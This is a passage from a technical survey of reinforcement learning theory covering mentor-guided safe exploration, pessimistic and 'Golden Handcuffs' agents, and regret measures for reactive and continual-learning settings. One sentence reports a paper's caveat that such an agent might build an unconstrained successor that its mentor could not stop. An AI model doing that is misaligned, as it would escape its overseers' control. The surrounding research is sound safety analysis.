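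Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, and a trap gave −30 at every step forever. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, and the dispensers were at least five moves from the start. The mentor had access to the trap locations and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. All the agents used γ = 0.99 and planned six steps ahead.

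Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor, and it deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq explored until they fell into traps. Comparing them with Mentee is uneven, since only Mentee had access to someone who knew where the traps were. Mentee's advantage over the mentor is more informative, since the mentor provided safety but no skill at finding rewards.

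Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and its other actions have no safety guarantee. If its beliefs generalise badly, it may destroy itself while taking the actions it expects to bring the most reward.

### Pessimism about unprecedented events

Cohen and Hutter (2020) address this remaining danger in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent selects models of the world, from most to least probable under its posterior, until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 0.95. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models.

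Pessimism discourages exploration, so this agent also needs a mentor. At each step it samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and calculates how much reward the mentor would get. It defers to the mentor if that amount exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. As with Mentee, the agent's value is eventually at least as high as the mentor's, and its probability of deferring goes to zero.

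The safety result concerns any event E that has never happened and that a program can detect within certain limits on time and memory. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E · w)

the agent never takes an action that makes E happen for the first time. Here w is the prior probability of the true environment μ. The constant c_E is the prior probability of an environment μ_E, divided by w. This μ_E behaves exactly like μ until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever.

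The proof is similar to that of the destruction theorem, but it replaces the imaginary heaven that forces the agent to try a neglected plan with an imaginary hell that deters it from causing an unprecedented event, E. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish μ_E from μ, so μ_E remains c_E times as probable as μ. If β is high enough, the agent always considers μ_E. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or defers. Nobody has to describe E to the agent or even think of it in advance.

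The required pessimism can be extreme. If w = 0.01 and c_E = 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act before the agent takes over, which would raise the probability of the true environment. If that probability reached 0.5, β = 0.999995 would be enough for the same guarantee. They don't offer a practical algorithm, because the calculations are intractable except for very simple classes of models.

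Another of the paper's examples shows a gap in the guarantee. A mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads pays 1 and tails only 1/2. The agent learns to favour heads. Let E be the event that an outside observer, weighing whether the choices come from a fair coin or a slightly biased one, becomes 99% certain of bias. E would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice, but with the pessimistic agent it happens with probability 1. For β close to 1, the agent almost certainly does not take the action that completes E, so the mentor must take it. An agent can therefore lead its mentor, one precedented step at a time, into a situation that the mentor would probably never have reached alone.

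### Golden Handcuffs and later work

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) also considers unprecedented events. It studies agents that must stay close to a learned imitation of a trusted policy, and shows that this constraint can become weak after an unprecedented event. It proposes an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the pessimistic agent. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward as low as −L, so an agent used to good rewards expects that it could gain little and lose a lot by trying something new. It maximises expected reward in the ordinary way, but hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below. It also hands over control at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, for periods that slowly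 lengthen.

If an event E can be described by a program of K bits and L is at least 2^(K + C), for some constant C, then the agent never causes E before a mentor has done so. This holds with certainty, and the required L does not depend on the complexity of the true environment. The agent also has a bound on how quickly it learns, which Mentee and the 2020 agent lack. Its shortfall at each step is the amount by which its value is below the best mentor's. Over T steps, the expected sum of the squared shortfalls grows no faster than about T^(2/3), so the expected sum of the shortfalls grows no faster than about T^(5/6).

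Making the agent safer weakens its performance guarantee. Ignoring C, L must be about a million to rule out events that take 20 bits to describe. At that value, the term 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3) in the bound on the squared shortfalls exceeds T until about step 10³⁸, so the bound is uninformative until then. With γ = 0.99, the random handovers alone also put a mentor in charge of about 70% of steps around step 1,000,000 and still 4% around step 10¹².

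Ebtekar and Cohen also note that no program can run the agent exactly, and that it avoids beneficial novelty as well as harmful novelty. They add that the agent might build a successor without its constraints, and that a mentor who took over later might be unable to stop that successor.

Any real version of such an agent would have to approximate the ideal Bayesian predictions. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) shows that a predictor with a small average error can still be badly wrong in rare environments or after actions that are rare in its training data. An agent that plans with such a predictor tends to seek out situations where its predictions are too optimistic. Even if the approximate agent defers at the same moments as the ideal one, it is not guaranteed to avoid a given event in a given environment.

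Some agents can achieve sublinear regret without a mentor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies bandits in which one action can cause irreparable harm but the agent may abstain. A cautious algorithm achieves this for any fixed distribution of inputs.

### The mentor also starts from the agent's history

The reward guarantees of Mentee, the pessimistic agent and Golden Handcuffs are still lenient, because each compares the agent's value with the value a mentor would obtain from h_t, the history the agent has already produced. Suppose a mentor acting from the beginning would earn 0.9 at every step, and Mentee destroys itself at step 100 because of a mistaken belief. A mentor taking over at step 101 could not earn anything either, so Mentee matches the mentor from then on. After a million steps, Mentee has earned at most 100, while the mentor would have earned 900,000 by acting from the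 beginning.

Separate safety theorems show that such a disaster is less likely for the pessimistic agent and Golden Handcuffs, if the event is simple enough to detect and the mentor avoids it. The bounds from Kosoy and from Plaut and colleagues include the lost 900,000, but they require stronger assumptions about the environment and the mentor.

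## Regret when an opponent or environment reacts to past actions

A mistake can also be irreversible because somebody remembers it. A customer who feels cheated once may never return, even though nothing physically prevents them from doing so. Game theorists study such situations as repeated games, in which the same players choose actions at every step and can base each choice on everything that has happened before. The usual measure of learning in repeated games, external regret, holds the other players' moves fixed, so it does not count the losses an agent causes itself by provoking them.

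### External regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, consider an environment that may react to everything the agent has done. Let u_t(a₁, …, a_t) be the agent's reward at step t, on a scale from 0 to 1, after it has taken the actions a₁ to a_t. External regret is then

max over y of E[Σ u_t(a₁, …, a_{t−1}, y) − Σ u_t(a₁, …, a_t)]

with both sums running from t = 1 to T. The comparator is a fixed action y, which replaces the agent's action at step t but none of its earlier actions. Its total is what the agent would have earned by taking y at every step while the environment went on reacting to the agent's real actions. Arora, Dekel and Tewari object that this could never happen, so it is unclear why anyone should use it as a benchmark.

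One of their examples is in effect Heaven or Hell, with α as the wrong first action. An agent that starts with α has no external regret, because replacing any later action would change nothing.

Value gaps also don't penalize that first action, but they do count how the environment will react to what the agent does next. External regret ignores both past and future reactions. The prisoner's dilemma shows the difference. Two players each cooperate or defect. In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026), both earn 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 1 and the other earns 0. A common strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move.

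An agent that always defects against a tit-for-tat player earns 0.2 per step after the first, when it could earn 0.6 by cooperating. Its external regret is still zero, because external regret holds the opponent's actions fixed, and cooperating against a defection earns 0 instead of 0.2. Two tit-for-tat players earn 0.6 each per step, but both have an external regret of 0.4 per step, because defecting against a cooperator earns 1. Whatever the opponent does, each act of cooperation adds at least 0.2 to external regret, so an agent with sublinear external regret must defect almost all the time. If both players have sublinear external regret, each one's average reward per step approaches 0.2.

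An agent can even lower its external regret by reducing the rewards available. Suppose that after a certain action, the environment gives zero reward at the next step, whatever the agent does then. An agent that repeats this action earns almost nothing, but so does every comparator. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe such an algorithm as "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

### Policy regret and bounded memory

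Arora, Dekel and Tewari propose policy regret instead, which lets the environment respond to the comparator:

max over y of Σ u_t(y, …, y) − E[Σ u_t(a₁, …, a_t)]

Every earlier action in the first sum is now y. The full definition also allows comparators that follow a fixed sequence of different actions. If the agent takes α first with probability p, its policy regret in the example above is about pT. A similar environment exists for any action the agent might take first, so no algorithm has sublinear policy regret in every reactive environment.

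Arora, Dekel and Tewari get a positive result by assuming that the environment has bounded memory. The reward at step t can depend on the current action and the m actions before it, but on nothing earlier. For example, a penalty for switching actions requires only m = 1.

Their method turns an ordinary bandit algorithm into one with low policy regret. The agent divides the run into batches of τ steps, with τ larger than m. At the start of each batch, the bandit algorithm picks an action, and the agent repeats it until the batch ends. The algorithm then receives the batch's average reward as if it were the result of a single step. After the first m steps of a batch, the environment remembers only the current action, so the reward is exactly what it would have been if the agent had always taken that action. If R(J) limits the algorithm's external regret over J decisions, then

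policy regret ≤ τ · R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ

The middle term adds m steps of regret for each batch, and the last accounts for an incomplete final batch. Longer batches reduce the middle term but leave the algorithm fewer decisions to learn from. If R(J) grows as √J, the best batch length is proportional to T^(1/3), and policy regret grows as T^(2/3).

EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm, has such a guarantee. With two actions, m = 1 and a million steps, the best batch length is about 74, and the bound on policy regret is about 40,000, or 0.04 per step. Without batches, the bound on EXP3's external regret over the same run is about 3,100. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since later work proved that no bandit algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T^(2/3) in general. For bandit problems with convex losses over a continuous range of actions, the batching method gives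 a policy regret bound that grows as T^(4/5).

### When low policy regret forces high external regret

Low policy regret does not guarantee low external regret, even though policy regret looks like the stricter measure. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves this with an environment in which no agent can keep both low.

The agent has two actions, 0 and 1. In the simplest version, the reward depends on the current action and the two before it. If the previous two actions were both 1, taking 1 again gives a reward of 1/2 and taking 0 gives a reward of 1. In every other case the reward is zero. The table lists the long-run average reward per step for agents that repeat a fixed pattern.

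| Repeated pattern | Reward | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Nine 1s, then 0 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Taking 0 after a long run of 1s gains 1/2 immediately but loses a total of 1 over the next two steps, which give no reward. The best fixed action is therefore 1. An agent with sublinear policy regret must take 1 almost always. Its external regret is then about T/2, because switching to 0 would have gained 1/2 at nearly every step, and external regret does not count the effect on later rewards.

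Conversely, every third 1 in a row adds 1/2 to external regret, so an agent with sublinear external regret must almost never take action 1 three times in a row. It can then collect the reward of 1 at most once in three steps, so its policy regret is at least about T/6. The published proof gives T/2 because it overlooks the pattern 1, 1, 0, but the theorem needs only linear growth. External regret is most lenient in the last row of the table, where the agent earns nothing and has no external regret.

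The two measures are identical if the environment ignores past actions. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues also prove that both are low in a two-player game if both players use stable algorithms with low external regret. An algorithm is stable if changing the opponent's last m moves hardly changes what the algorithm does next. EXP3 and multiplicative weights are both stable. Multiplicative weights shifts a little probability towards the more successful actions at each step. In a run of T steps, each step changes its probabilities by only about 1/√T. If T = 1,000,000 and m = 10, changing the opponent's last ten moves therefore shifts the probabilities by about 0.01.

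This agreement covers only short-term reactions. For players with longer memories, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues replace just the last m actions in the comparator's history. An opponent who adjusts slowly could react strongly over thousands of steps, and this version of policy regret would leave out most of that reaction.

### Counting the next few steps

Other measures count some of the opponent's reactions. In 2005, Martin Zinkevich proposed response regret, which includes the consequences of an action over the next few steps. For example, if the agent that always defects against tit-for-tat cooperates once and then goes back to defecting, it loses 0.2 at first but gains 0.8 at the next step, when the opponent cooperates. A measure that counts both steps therefore records a missed gain of 0.6, where external regret records none. Response regret is still lenient towards lasting damage, because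 it counts only the losses within those few steps, even if the opponent retaliates forever. Liu and colleagues also object that minimising response regret is computationally intractable, because the agent has to store a strategy whose size grows exponentially with the length of the history.

*How to Combine Expert (and Novice) Advice When Actions Impact the Environment?* (de Farias and Megiddo, 2003) goes further by letting the agent test whole strategies, called experts. Standard experts algorithms guarantee that the agent does as well as the best expert would have done on the same sequence of environment states. This paper's algorithm instead follows one expert for a stretch, credits it with the average reward, which includes the effect of the opponent's reactions, and uses longer stretches over time. Against tit-for-tat, ten steps of cooperation after a defection average 0.54, compared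 with 0.28 for ten steps of defection after cooperation. The algorithm can therefore induce cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where earlier experts algorithms converged on defection. A sequel, *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments* (Farias and Megiddo, 2004), adds that when the environment reacts, an expert's value needs a subtler definition and the agent has to balance exploration and exploitation more carefully.

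These tests are informative only if their results depend little on what the agent did before. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) states this condition formally and calls opponents who satisfy it flexible. For each expert, there must be a fixed number μ such that following the expert for s steps from any history gives an average reward that differs from μ by at most c/s^r in expectation, for some constants c and r > 1/4.

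A player who cooperates until the first offence and then retaliates forever is not flexible. Neither is a player who uses fictitious play, a learning rule that responds to the average of the other player's past moves. Suppose an agent and a partner using fictitious play earn a reward only when their actions match, and the agent has taken the first action for 1,000 steps. The partner will switch to the second action only after the agent has taken it more than 1,000 times, so trying it for 500 steps earns nothing, even though it is just as good in the long run. The partner always adapts eventually, but it takes longer to do so when the history is longer.

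### Opponents who respond even slightly

Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2010) argue that minimising external regret can lead to unrealistic behaviour because it ignores how a player's actions affect what opponents do later. They also find that no player can guarantee low regret once regret is amended to include this effect. The journal version, *On the impossibility of achieving no regrets in repeated games* (2012), states that a single slightly responsive player is enough to cause the problem.

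A small response can make policy regret grow linearly if it lasts. Suppose one of two possible first moves makes the opponent lower all the agent's later rewards by 0.01, and the agent doesn't know which move it is. Its policy regret is then at least about 0.005T against one of the two possible opponents. Liu and colleagues cite the 2012 result as showing that external regret cannot be kept low against responsive players. That seems to be a misreading, since the impossibility result concerns policy regret, and EXP3's guarantee for external regret holds against any adaptive opponent.

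Loftin and Oliehoek ask whether forgiving partners would help. They call a partner open-ended if each expert has the same long-run average reward from every history, so no mistake has permanent consequences. Their game has N actions, and both players earn 1 when their actions match and 0 otherwise. For any learning algorithm, they construct an open-ended partner that defeats it:

- If the algorithm eventually settles on one action, the partner plays at random until it has almost certainly settled. From then on, the partner rewards only an action that the algorithm is unlikely to have chosen.
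- If the algorithm never settles, the partner plays at random after each change of action, for long enough that the agent will almost certainly change again. The partner would match the agent after that, but the agent rarely waits to find out.

A combination of these partners covers algorithms that sometimes settle and sometimes don't. With N actions, the agent's average reward per step falls short of the best expert's by at least about ½ · ((N − 2)/N)², or 0.32 when N = 10. Some of these partners follow strategies that no program can compute, so it is still unknown whether an agent could succeed against every computable partner.

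Loftin and Oliehoek then try a more lenient criterion, open-ended regret, which compares the agent with the best expert starting from the worst possible history. An agent that has provoked permanent retaliation has no regret under this measure, because the expert would face the same retaliation. But the impossibility result still holds, because the expert does equally well in the long run with an open-ended partner, whatever the history. Excusing the agent's past actions is therefore not enough to avoid the result when the comparator's rewards can come arbitrarily late. Discounted criteria avoid this difficulty by limiting how far into the future those rewards count.

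### Repeated Policy Regret

Liu and colleagues take up the problem again with Repeated Policy Regret, or RP-Regret. Let G(π, σ) be the agent's expected total reward over T steps when it follows the strategies π and its opponents follow σ. Both may change over time, and both may depend on the history. RP-Regret is

max over π′ of G(π′, σ) − G(π, σ)

RP-Regret holds the opponents' strategies fixed, rather than their moves as external regret does, so a comparator that behaves differently meets different reactions. This comparator can also react to the history, whereas the comparator in the 2012 definition of policy regret follows a sequence of actions fixed in advance.

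In the prisoner's dilemma, the two measures give opposite verdicts on tit-for-tat. The table shows long-run averages per step.

| Agent | Opponent | Agent's reward | External regret | RP-Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Always defects | Tit-for-tat | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Always defects | Always defects | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Against tit-for-tat, a defection gains the agent 0.4 immediately. At the next step, the agent earns 0.6 less than under continued cooperation if it cooperates, or 0.4 less if it defects again. Defecting therefore increases the agent's total reward only at the last step, so the total RP-Regret of two tit-for-tat players is 0.4 regardless of the run's length. Low RP-Regret permits cooperation but does not guarantee it, as the last row shows. If the opponent always defects, the agent can earn at most 0.2 per step.

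#### What has to be forgotten

Liu and colleagues prove that sublinear RP-Regret is impossible in general unless both the comparator and the opponents are limited. The comparator must not change its strategy too quickly, and it must have imperfect recall. In a coin-guessing game, an opponent can always show the side that the agent is less likely to guess, so the agent is wrong at least half the time in expectation. A comparator that could change its strategy freely would guess every coin correctly. So would one with a fixed strategy and perfect recall, because it could choose each guess based on the length of the history.

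The opponents must also have imperfect recall, and a short memory alone is not enough. Liu and colleagues describe an opponent that reacts to the agent's first move at step two and then copies its own previous move forever. This opponent never looks back more than one step, but the agent's first move still determines how it behaves for the rest of the game.

For this reason, most of the positive results assume that memory fades. If two histories agree on their last L steps, the probability of any action after one must be at least 1 − κ^(L+1) times its probability after the other, for some constant κ below 1. With κ = 1/8 and three shared steps, the two probabilities can differ by only about 0.02%.

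The condition also applies when the histories share no recent steps. In that case it excludes tit-for-tat, whose probability of cooperating jumps from 0 to 1 after a single move, so the condition does not cover Liu and colleagues' main example of good play. A noisy tit-for-tat player copies the last move with some probability and otherwise does the opposite. It satisfies the condition with κ = 1/8 only if that probability is at most 53%, which means it barely reacts to the last move.

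#### The local version

RP-Regret is hard to minimise even when these conditions hold, because changes of strategy at different steps interact. Liu and colleagues therefore define a local version that considers one change at a time:

max over π′ of Σ [G(π with step s taken from π′, σ) − G(π, σ)]

where the sum runs over all steps s. After the change, the agent returns to its own strategy, though it may now face a different history. For the agent that always defects against tit-for-tat, switching to cooperation at one step gains the same 0.6 as in the two-step calculation above. (Deviation regret, the subject of the next section, also evaluates changes to the agent's own policy.) The sum is linear in the changes, so the agent can minimise it by gradient descent, adjusting its strategy a little at each step in the direction that would have increased its reward.

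The proof requires κ to be at most 1/(2(N + 2)) for N players, which is 1/8 for two. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of past steps the agent considers. In the prisoner's dilemma with κ = 1/8, reducing the average local regret to about 0.02 takes roughly 10¹⁶ steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, even if the comparator changes very little.

Another algorithm minimises RP-Regret itself, provided that the opponents change their strategies slowly. The opponents can react strongly to a limited number of recent steps as long as they sometimes act at random, so a tit-for-tat player who picks a random move 5% of the time qualifies. However, both algorithms use the opponents' full strategies in their updates, including how the opponents would have reacted to histories that never occurred. An agent that sees only the opponents' moves would have to estimate those strategies.

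### Why limited memory works like recoverability

If only the agent's last m actions affect how the environment responds, we can treat those actions as the environment's state. The agent can then reach any state within m steps by taking the right actions, so the environment is communicating and the agent can recover from a mistake within m steps. This is why m appears in the bound for batching, much as the diameter D appears in the regret bound for communicating MDPs. Ryabko and Hutter proved that agents can learn in environments that allow rapid recovery from mistakes, and Arora, Dekel and Tewari note that bounded memory serves the same purpose as that assumption.

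Treating histories of m actions as states gives k^m possible states when there are k actions, or more than a million for two actions and a memory of 20 steps. The batching bound compares the agent only with fixed actions, so it avoids this exponential growth and increases in proportion to m.

The opponent who copies their own last move remembers very little, so there are few states, but the agent cannot change what this opponent remembers. Once the opponent starts to defect, the agent is trapped. Fading memory rules this out. Liu and colleagues show that if all players use fixed strategies with fading memory, the agent's long-run average reward is the same from every starting history.

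Loftin and Oliehoek's open-ended partners have no traps either, but recovery from a mistake can take longer and longer as the game goes on. An agent that tests an action for any planned length of time may therefore give up just before the partner would have responded.

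## Deviation regret for agents that learn without restarts

*Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2025) proposed deviation regret for agents that keep learning as long as they run. Like the local version of RP-Regret, deviation regret compares an agent with altered versions of itself, but it keeps the alteration in place and evaluates it from every history the agent has reached.

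An agent that learns without restarts gets only one run, so nobody can estimate its expected total reward by repeating the run from the same starting point. Its average reward is easy to record but hard to interpret. If the environment has rich and poor regions and the agent cannot move between them, a high average may only mean that the agent was lucky to end up in a rich one. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, make a similar point about deployed systems, where irreversible failures and shutdowns divide the environment into separate regions. They recommend deviation regret as one alternative to average reward.

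Elelimy and colleagues go further and call the usual assumptions about MDPs, such as the ability to return to any state, antithetical to continual learning. However, *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) shows that an agent can be a continual learner even under such assumptions. For example, a robot with too little memory for its world may have to keep adapting even though it can always drive back to where it was. Irreversibility is therefore a better argument for deviation regret than continual learning is.

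### Hindsight rationality in repeated games

The idea comes from game theory. Morrill, Sarfati and colleagues (2020), in *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play*, consider a learner who plays the same game many times against opponents who may change. In round t, the learner uses strategy π_t and the opponents use strategies o_t. A deviation φ is a rule that turns any strategy into another one. The learner's regret for not having applied φ is

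Σ [u(φ(π_t), o_t) − u(π_t, o_t)]

where u is the learner's expected payoff in one round and the sum runs over all rounds. The learner is rational in hindsight, with respect to a set of deviations, if the average regret for each of them falls to zero or below.

External regret allows only deviations that ignore π_t and replace it with one fixed strategy. Morrill and colleagues show what this misses with a game about a couple's evening out. Player one first chooses normal or upgraded seats, at no extra cost, and then both players choose event X or event Y. With normal seats, player one gets 2 if both go to Y, 1 if both go to X, and nothing if they go to different events. Upgraded seats add 1 whenever they meet. If the players always meet, half the time at each event, and player one never upgrades, player one averages 1.5. No fixed strategy does better, because even the best one, upgrading and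 always going to Y, gets 3 half the time and nothing otherwise. Upgrading but otherwise playing as before would average 2.5.

There are many ways to modify a strategy, which Morrill and colleagues compare to the choices of a driver who receives route recommendations. The driver might follow the recommendations to some part of the city and ignore them from then on, depart from them at a single junction, or ignore them until reaching a certain area and then start following them. Each kind of deviation can reveal gains that the others miss, and Morrill and colleagues prove that no tractable kind covers all the rest.

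Every round of a repeated game starts from the beginning, so an agent can correct a bad opening move in the next round. Elelimy and colleagues also use deviations, but in a setting without restarts.

### A new world at every step

Their environment is a history process, much the same general kind of environment that Leike uses, written as a function e of the history and the next action. After a history h, the rest of the process is itself an environment:

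e_h(h′, a) = e(h · h′, a)

Here h · h′ is the history h followed by the further history h′. Elelimy and colleagues call each such environment a world, and say that the agent creates a sequence of worlds as it acts. A robot that has broken its arm is in a world where robots have one arm, and is judged by how well it does in that world.

The agent has a limited set Π of policies it can represent, which map its own summary of the history to actions. A learning rule σ selects a policy from Π after each new history. A deviation φ turns each policy in Π into another, for instance by changing the action in one situation or shifting the weights of a neural network. The deviation regret for φ is

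ρ = (1/T) · Σ (D_t − A_t)

with the sum running from t = 1 to T, where

A_t = E[r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^(H−1) r_{t+H−1} | σ, h_{t−1}]

and D_t is the same expected sum with φ(σ) in place of σ.

A_t is the reward the agent can expect over the next H steps if it keeps following its learning rule. D_t is the reward it could expect if φ altered every policy the learning rule selected during those steps. The altered agent still learns, but from the consequences of its altered behaviour. Both start from h_{t−1}, the history that the agent's real choices produced, so any reward already collected or lost cancels out.

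The discounting starts over at each t, so the agent's millionth world counts as much as its first. Dividing the sum by T gives an average over worlds. The evaluation horizon H should be long enough for γ^H to be small. With γ = 0.99, γ^H is about 0.01 at H = 459 steps.

Elelimy and colleagues want ρ to approach zero for every deviation in a chosen set Φ, whatever the environment. Because a harmful deviation has negative regret, it makes more sense to require only that no deviation's regret stays above zero. Their main example is the set of external deviations, each of which replaces every policy with one fixed policy from Π. The agent must then do at least as well, on average over the worlds it meets, as any single policy it could have used in all of them.

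How strict this criterion is depends on the set of deviations, Π. Suppose the environment is an MDP, the agent can identify its state, and Π includes the best policy. With an infinite horizon, the regret for deviating to that policy equals the average value gap. A smaller set makes the criterion easier to satisfy. No deviation can earn more than the best achievable value, so a weakly asymptotically optimal agent such as BayesExp has no lasting deviation regret for any deviation in any computable environment. But no program can run BayesExp on the class of all computable environments, and Elelimy and colleagues are interested in agents much smaller than their world. They prove that one can estimate deviation regret but give no algorithm that drives it to zero.

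### Estimating a return that never occurred

The rewards the agent receives are direct estimates of A_t. D_t is harder, because the agent never followed the deviation and cannot go back to try. Elelimy and colleagues estimate it by importance sampling, which reweights what the agent did according to how likely the deviation would have been to do the same. For the H steps starting at t, the weight is a product of ratios:

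W_t = Π [probability of a_i under φ(π_i) / probability of a_i under π_i]

with i running from t to t + H − 1. The estimate of D_t is W_t times the discounted reward the agent received over those steps.

In an example with H = 1, an agent tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions. The first gives a reward of 3 and the second gives 1. The deviation always takes the first action. When the agent takes the first action, the weight is 1/0.5 = 2 and the estimate is 2 × 3 = 6. When it takes the second, the weight and the estimate are both zero. The estimate averages 3, the reward the deviation would have received. The agent's average reward is 2, so the deviation regret is 1.

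(The algorithm as printed in the paper subtracts in the opposite order, agent minus deviation, and would return −1 here. Anyone who implemented it literally would mistake failure for success. The appendix has the order right.)

Elelimy and colleagues prove that this estimator is consistent if the agent takes every action with probability at least c > 0 at every step. That is, for every ε > 0, the probability that the estimate is within ε of the true deviation regret approaches 1 as T grows. In the proof, fewer than H windows extend past step T and are therefore incomplete, so their effect on the average vanishes. The estimates from the complete windows are unbiased and bounded, so their errors tend to cancel.

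The published proof applies a theorem about sequences in which each error has mean zero given the earlier ones. Windows that start at neighbouring steps share most of their rewards, so their errors do not satisfy this condition. One can repair the argument by dividing the windows into H groups, so that windows in the same group do not overlap, and applying the theorem to each group.

#### The price of a long horizon

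Each ratio in the product can be as large as 1/c, so W_t can reach c^(−H). The table gives this limit for several values.

| Lowest probability of any action, c | H = 10 | H = 50 | H = 459 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,024 | 10¹⁵ | 10¹³⁸ |
| 0.1 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁵⁰ | 10⁴⁵⁹ |
| 0.01 | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10⁹¹⁸ |

With c = 0.1 and H = 10, the largest weight is 10 billion. If the deviation always takes an action that the agent takes 10% of the time, the agent matches it for ten steps in a row about once in 10 billion tries. A window where this happens gets the largest weight, and every other window gets zero. In a run of a million steps, the agent will almost certainly never do this, so the estimated deviation return will be close to zero and the agent will appear to have no regret, however good the deviation is. For rewards between −1 and 1, the paper's bound requires about 7 × 10²⁴ steps before the estimate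 is within 0.1 of the true value with 95% confidence.

The first row is the best case for two actions, an agent that always chooses at random. Even in this case, the horizon that suits γ = 0.99 gives weights of up to 10¹³⁸. Elelimy and colleagues also prove consistency for an infinite horizon by extending the estimator's lookahead as data accumulate. In their calculation, the lookahead after T steps is about ln T/(4|ln c|). With c = 0.1, that is 1.5 steps after a million steps and 3 after a trillion.

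Small deviations are much easier to evaluate. If φ raises the probability of an action from 0.50 to 0.55 at every step, no importance weight over ten steps exceeds 2.6. The estimator is therefore more useful for checking whether a slight change would have helped than for comparing the agent with a very different policy. Elelimy and colleagues also mention that practical versions could use lower-variance forms of importance sampling.

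The exploration condition causes a separate problem in environments with traps. The randomness that makes deviation regret possible to estimate can also lead the agent into a trap, and deviation regret barely reflects the resulting loss. In Kosoy's two-state example, an agent that takes the fatal action b with probability 0.1 at every step stays out of the trap for about nine steps and earns about 9 units of reward. Over a million steps with γ = 0.99 and an infinite horizon, its expected deviation regret relative to "always a" is only about 0.0009, on a scale where a steady reward of 1 is worth 100.

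### STAY or SWITCH

Elelimy and colleagues use a two-state MDP to show how deviation regret differs from policy regret, which compares the agent with a policy followed from the start. The agent begins in state 2. STAY gives a reward of 2 in state 2 and 1 in state 1. SWITCH moves the agent to the other state and always gives a reward of −10. The discount factor is 1/2.

An agent that always chooses STAY has a return of 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … = 4. An agent cannot know that this is best without trying SWITCH, since state 1 might have given far more reward. Suppose it tries SWITCH once and ends up in state 1. If it stays there, its return is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. If it switches back and stays in state 2, its return is −10 + 1/2 × 4 = −8. Under deviation regret, an agent that remains in state 1 forever is therefore behaving correctly. Elelimy and colleagues ask whether it makes sense to keep comparing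 this agent with one that never left state 2.

Deviation regret includes the loss from the experiment. When the agent switches, its expected discounted return is −10 + 1/2 × 2 = −9 instead of 4, a gap of 13. If the switch was certain in advance, the gap was 6.5 one step earlier, 3.25 the step before that, and so on. These gaps add up to at most 26, an average of at most 0.0026 per step over 10,000 steps. Without discounting, the agent loses 1 unit of reward at every step after the switch, nearly 10,000 in all if it switches early.

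For other discount factors, going back is better than staying if

−10 + 2γ/(1 − γ) > 1/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives −10 + 10γ + 2γ > 1, so γ must exceed 11/12, or about 0.917. With γ = 0.99, going back is worth 188 and staying is worth 100. An agent that stays in state 1 then has a deviation regret of about 88 at every step, and Elelimy and colleagues note that policy regret and deviation regret coincide in such a case. This holds only if Φ includes the deviation "SWITCH in state 1 and STAY in state 2". If Φ contains only "always STAY", an agent that stays in state 1 has no regret for any γ, because that policy would keep it there too.

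In an earlier paper with the same title, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) suggest using no discounting and letting H determine how far ahead the agent should look. Staying in state 1 then gives a total reward of H, and going back gives −10 + 2(H − 1), so going back is better when H is at least 13.

The agent in this example can undo its mistake at any time for a penalty of 10, but it doesn't because a discount factor of 1/2 gives it an effective horizon of two steps. Someone who cares about all 10,000 steps would want it to go back. The example is an argument for a short horizon, which is a different kind of leniency from starting the comparator in a state that no agent can leave.

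### A swimmer that stops swimming well

Elelimy and colleagues also tested whether deviation regret can diagnose a failure to learn. They took Swimmer, a simulated robot that learns to propel itself through a fluid, and removed the restarts that normally interrupt training. They trained ten agents with PPO, a widely used algorithm that improves a neural-network policy in small steps, using γ = 0.99 and standard settings. Each agent had a different random seed and ran for 50 million steps. All ten improved at first, some for longer than others, but all had failed by about 20 million steps.

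The robot's reward might fall because it has got into a position from which no policy could recover, or because its network is too small to represent a good policy. To test these explanations, Elelimy and colleagues saved copies of each agent's network during training and used these checkpoints as deviations. They picked the best checkpoint for each agent and sampled the discounted return it would have obtained from various points in the agent's history. When the agents were failing, the checkpoint's return was almost always higher than the agent's own.

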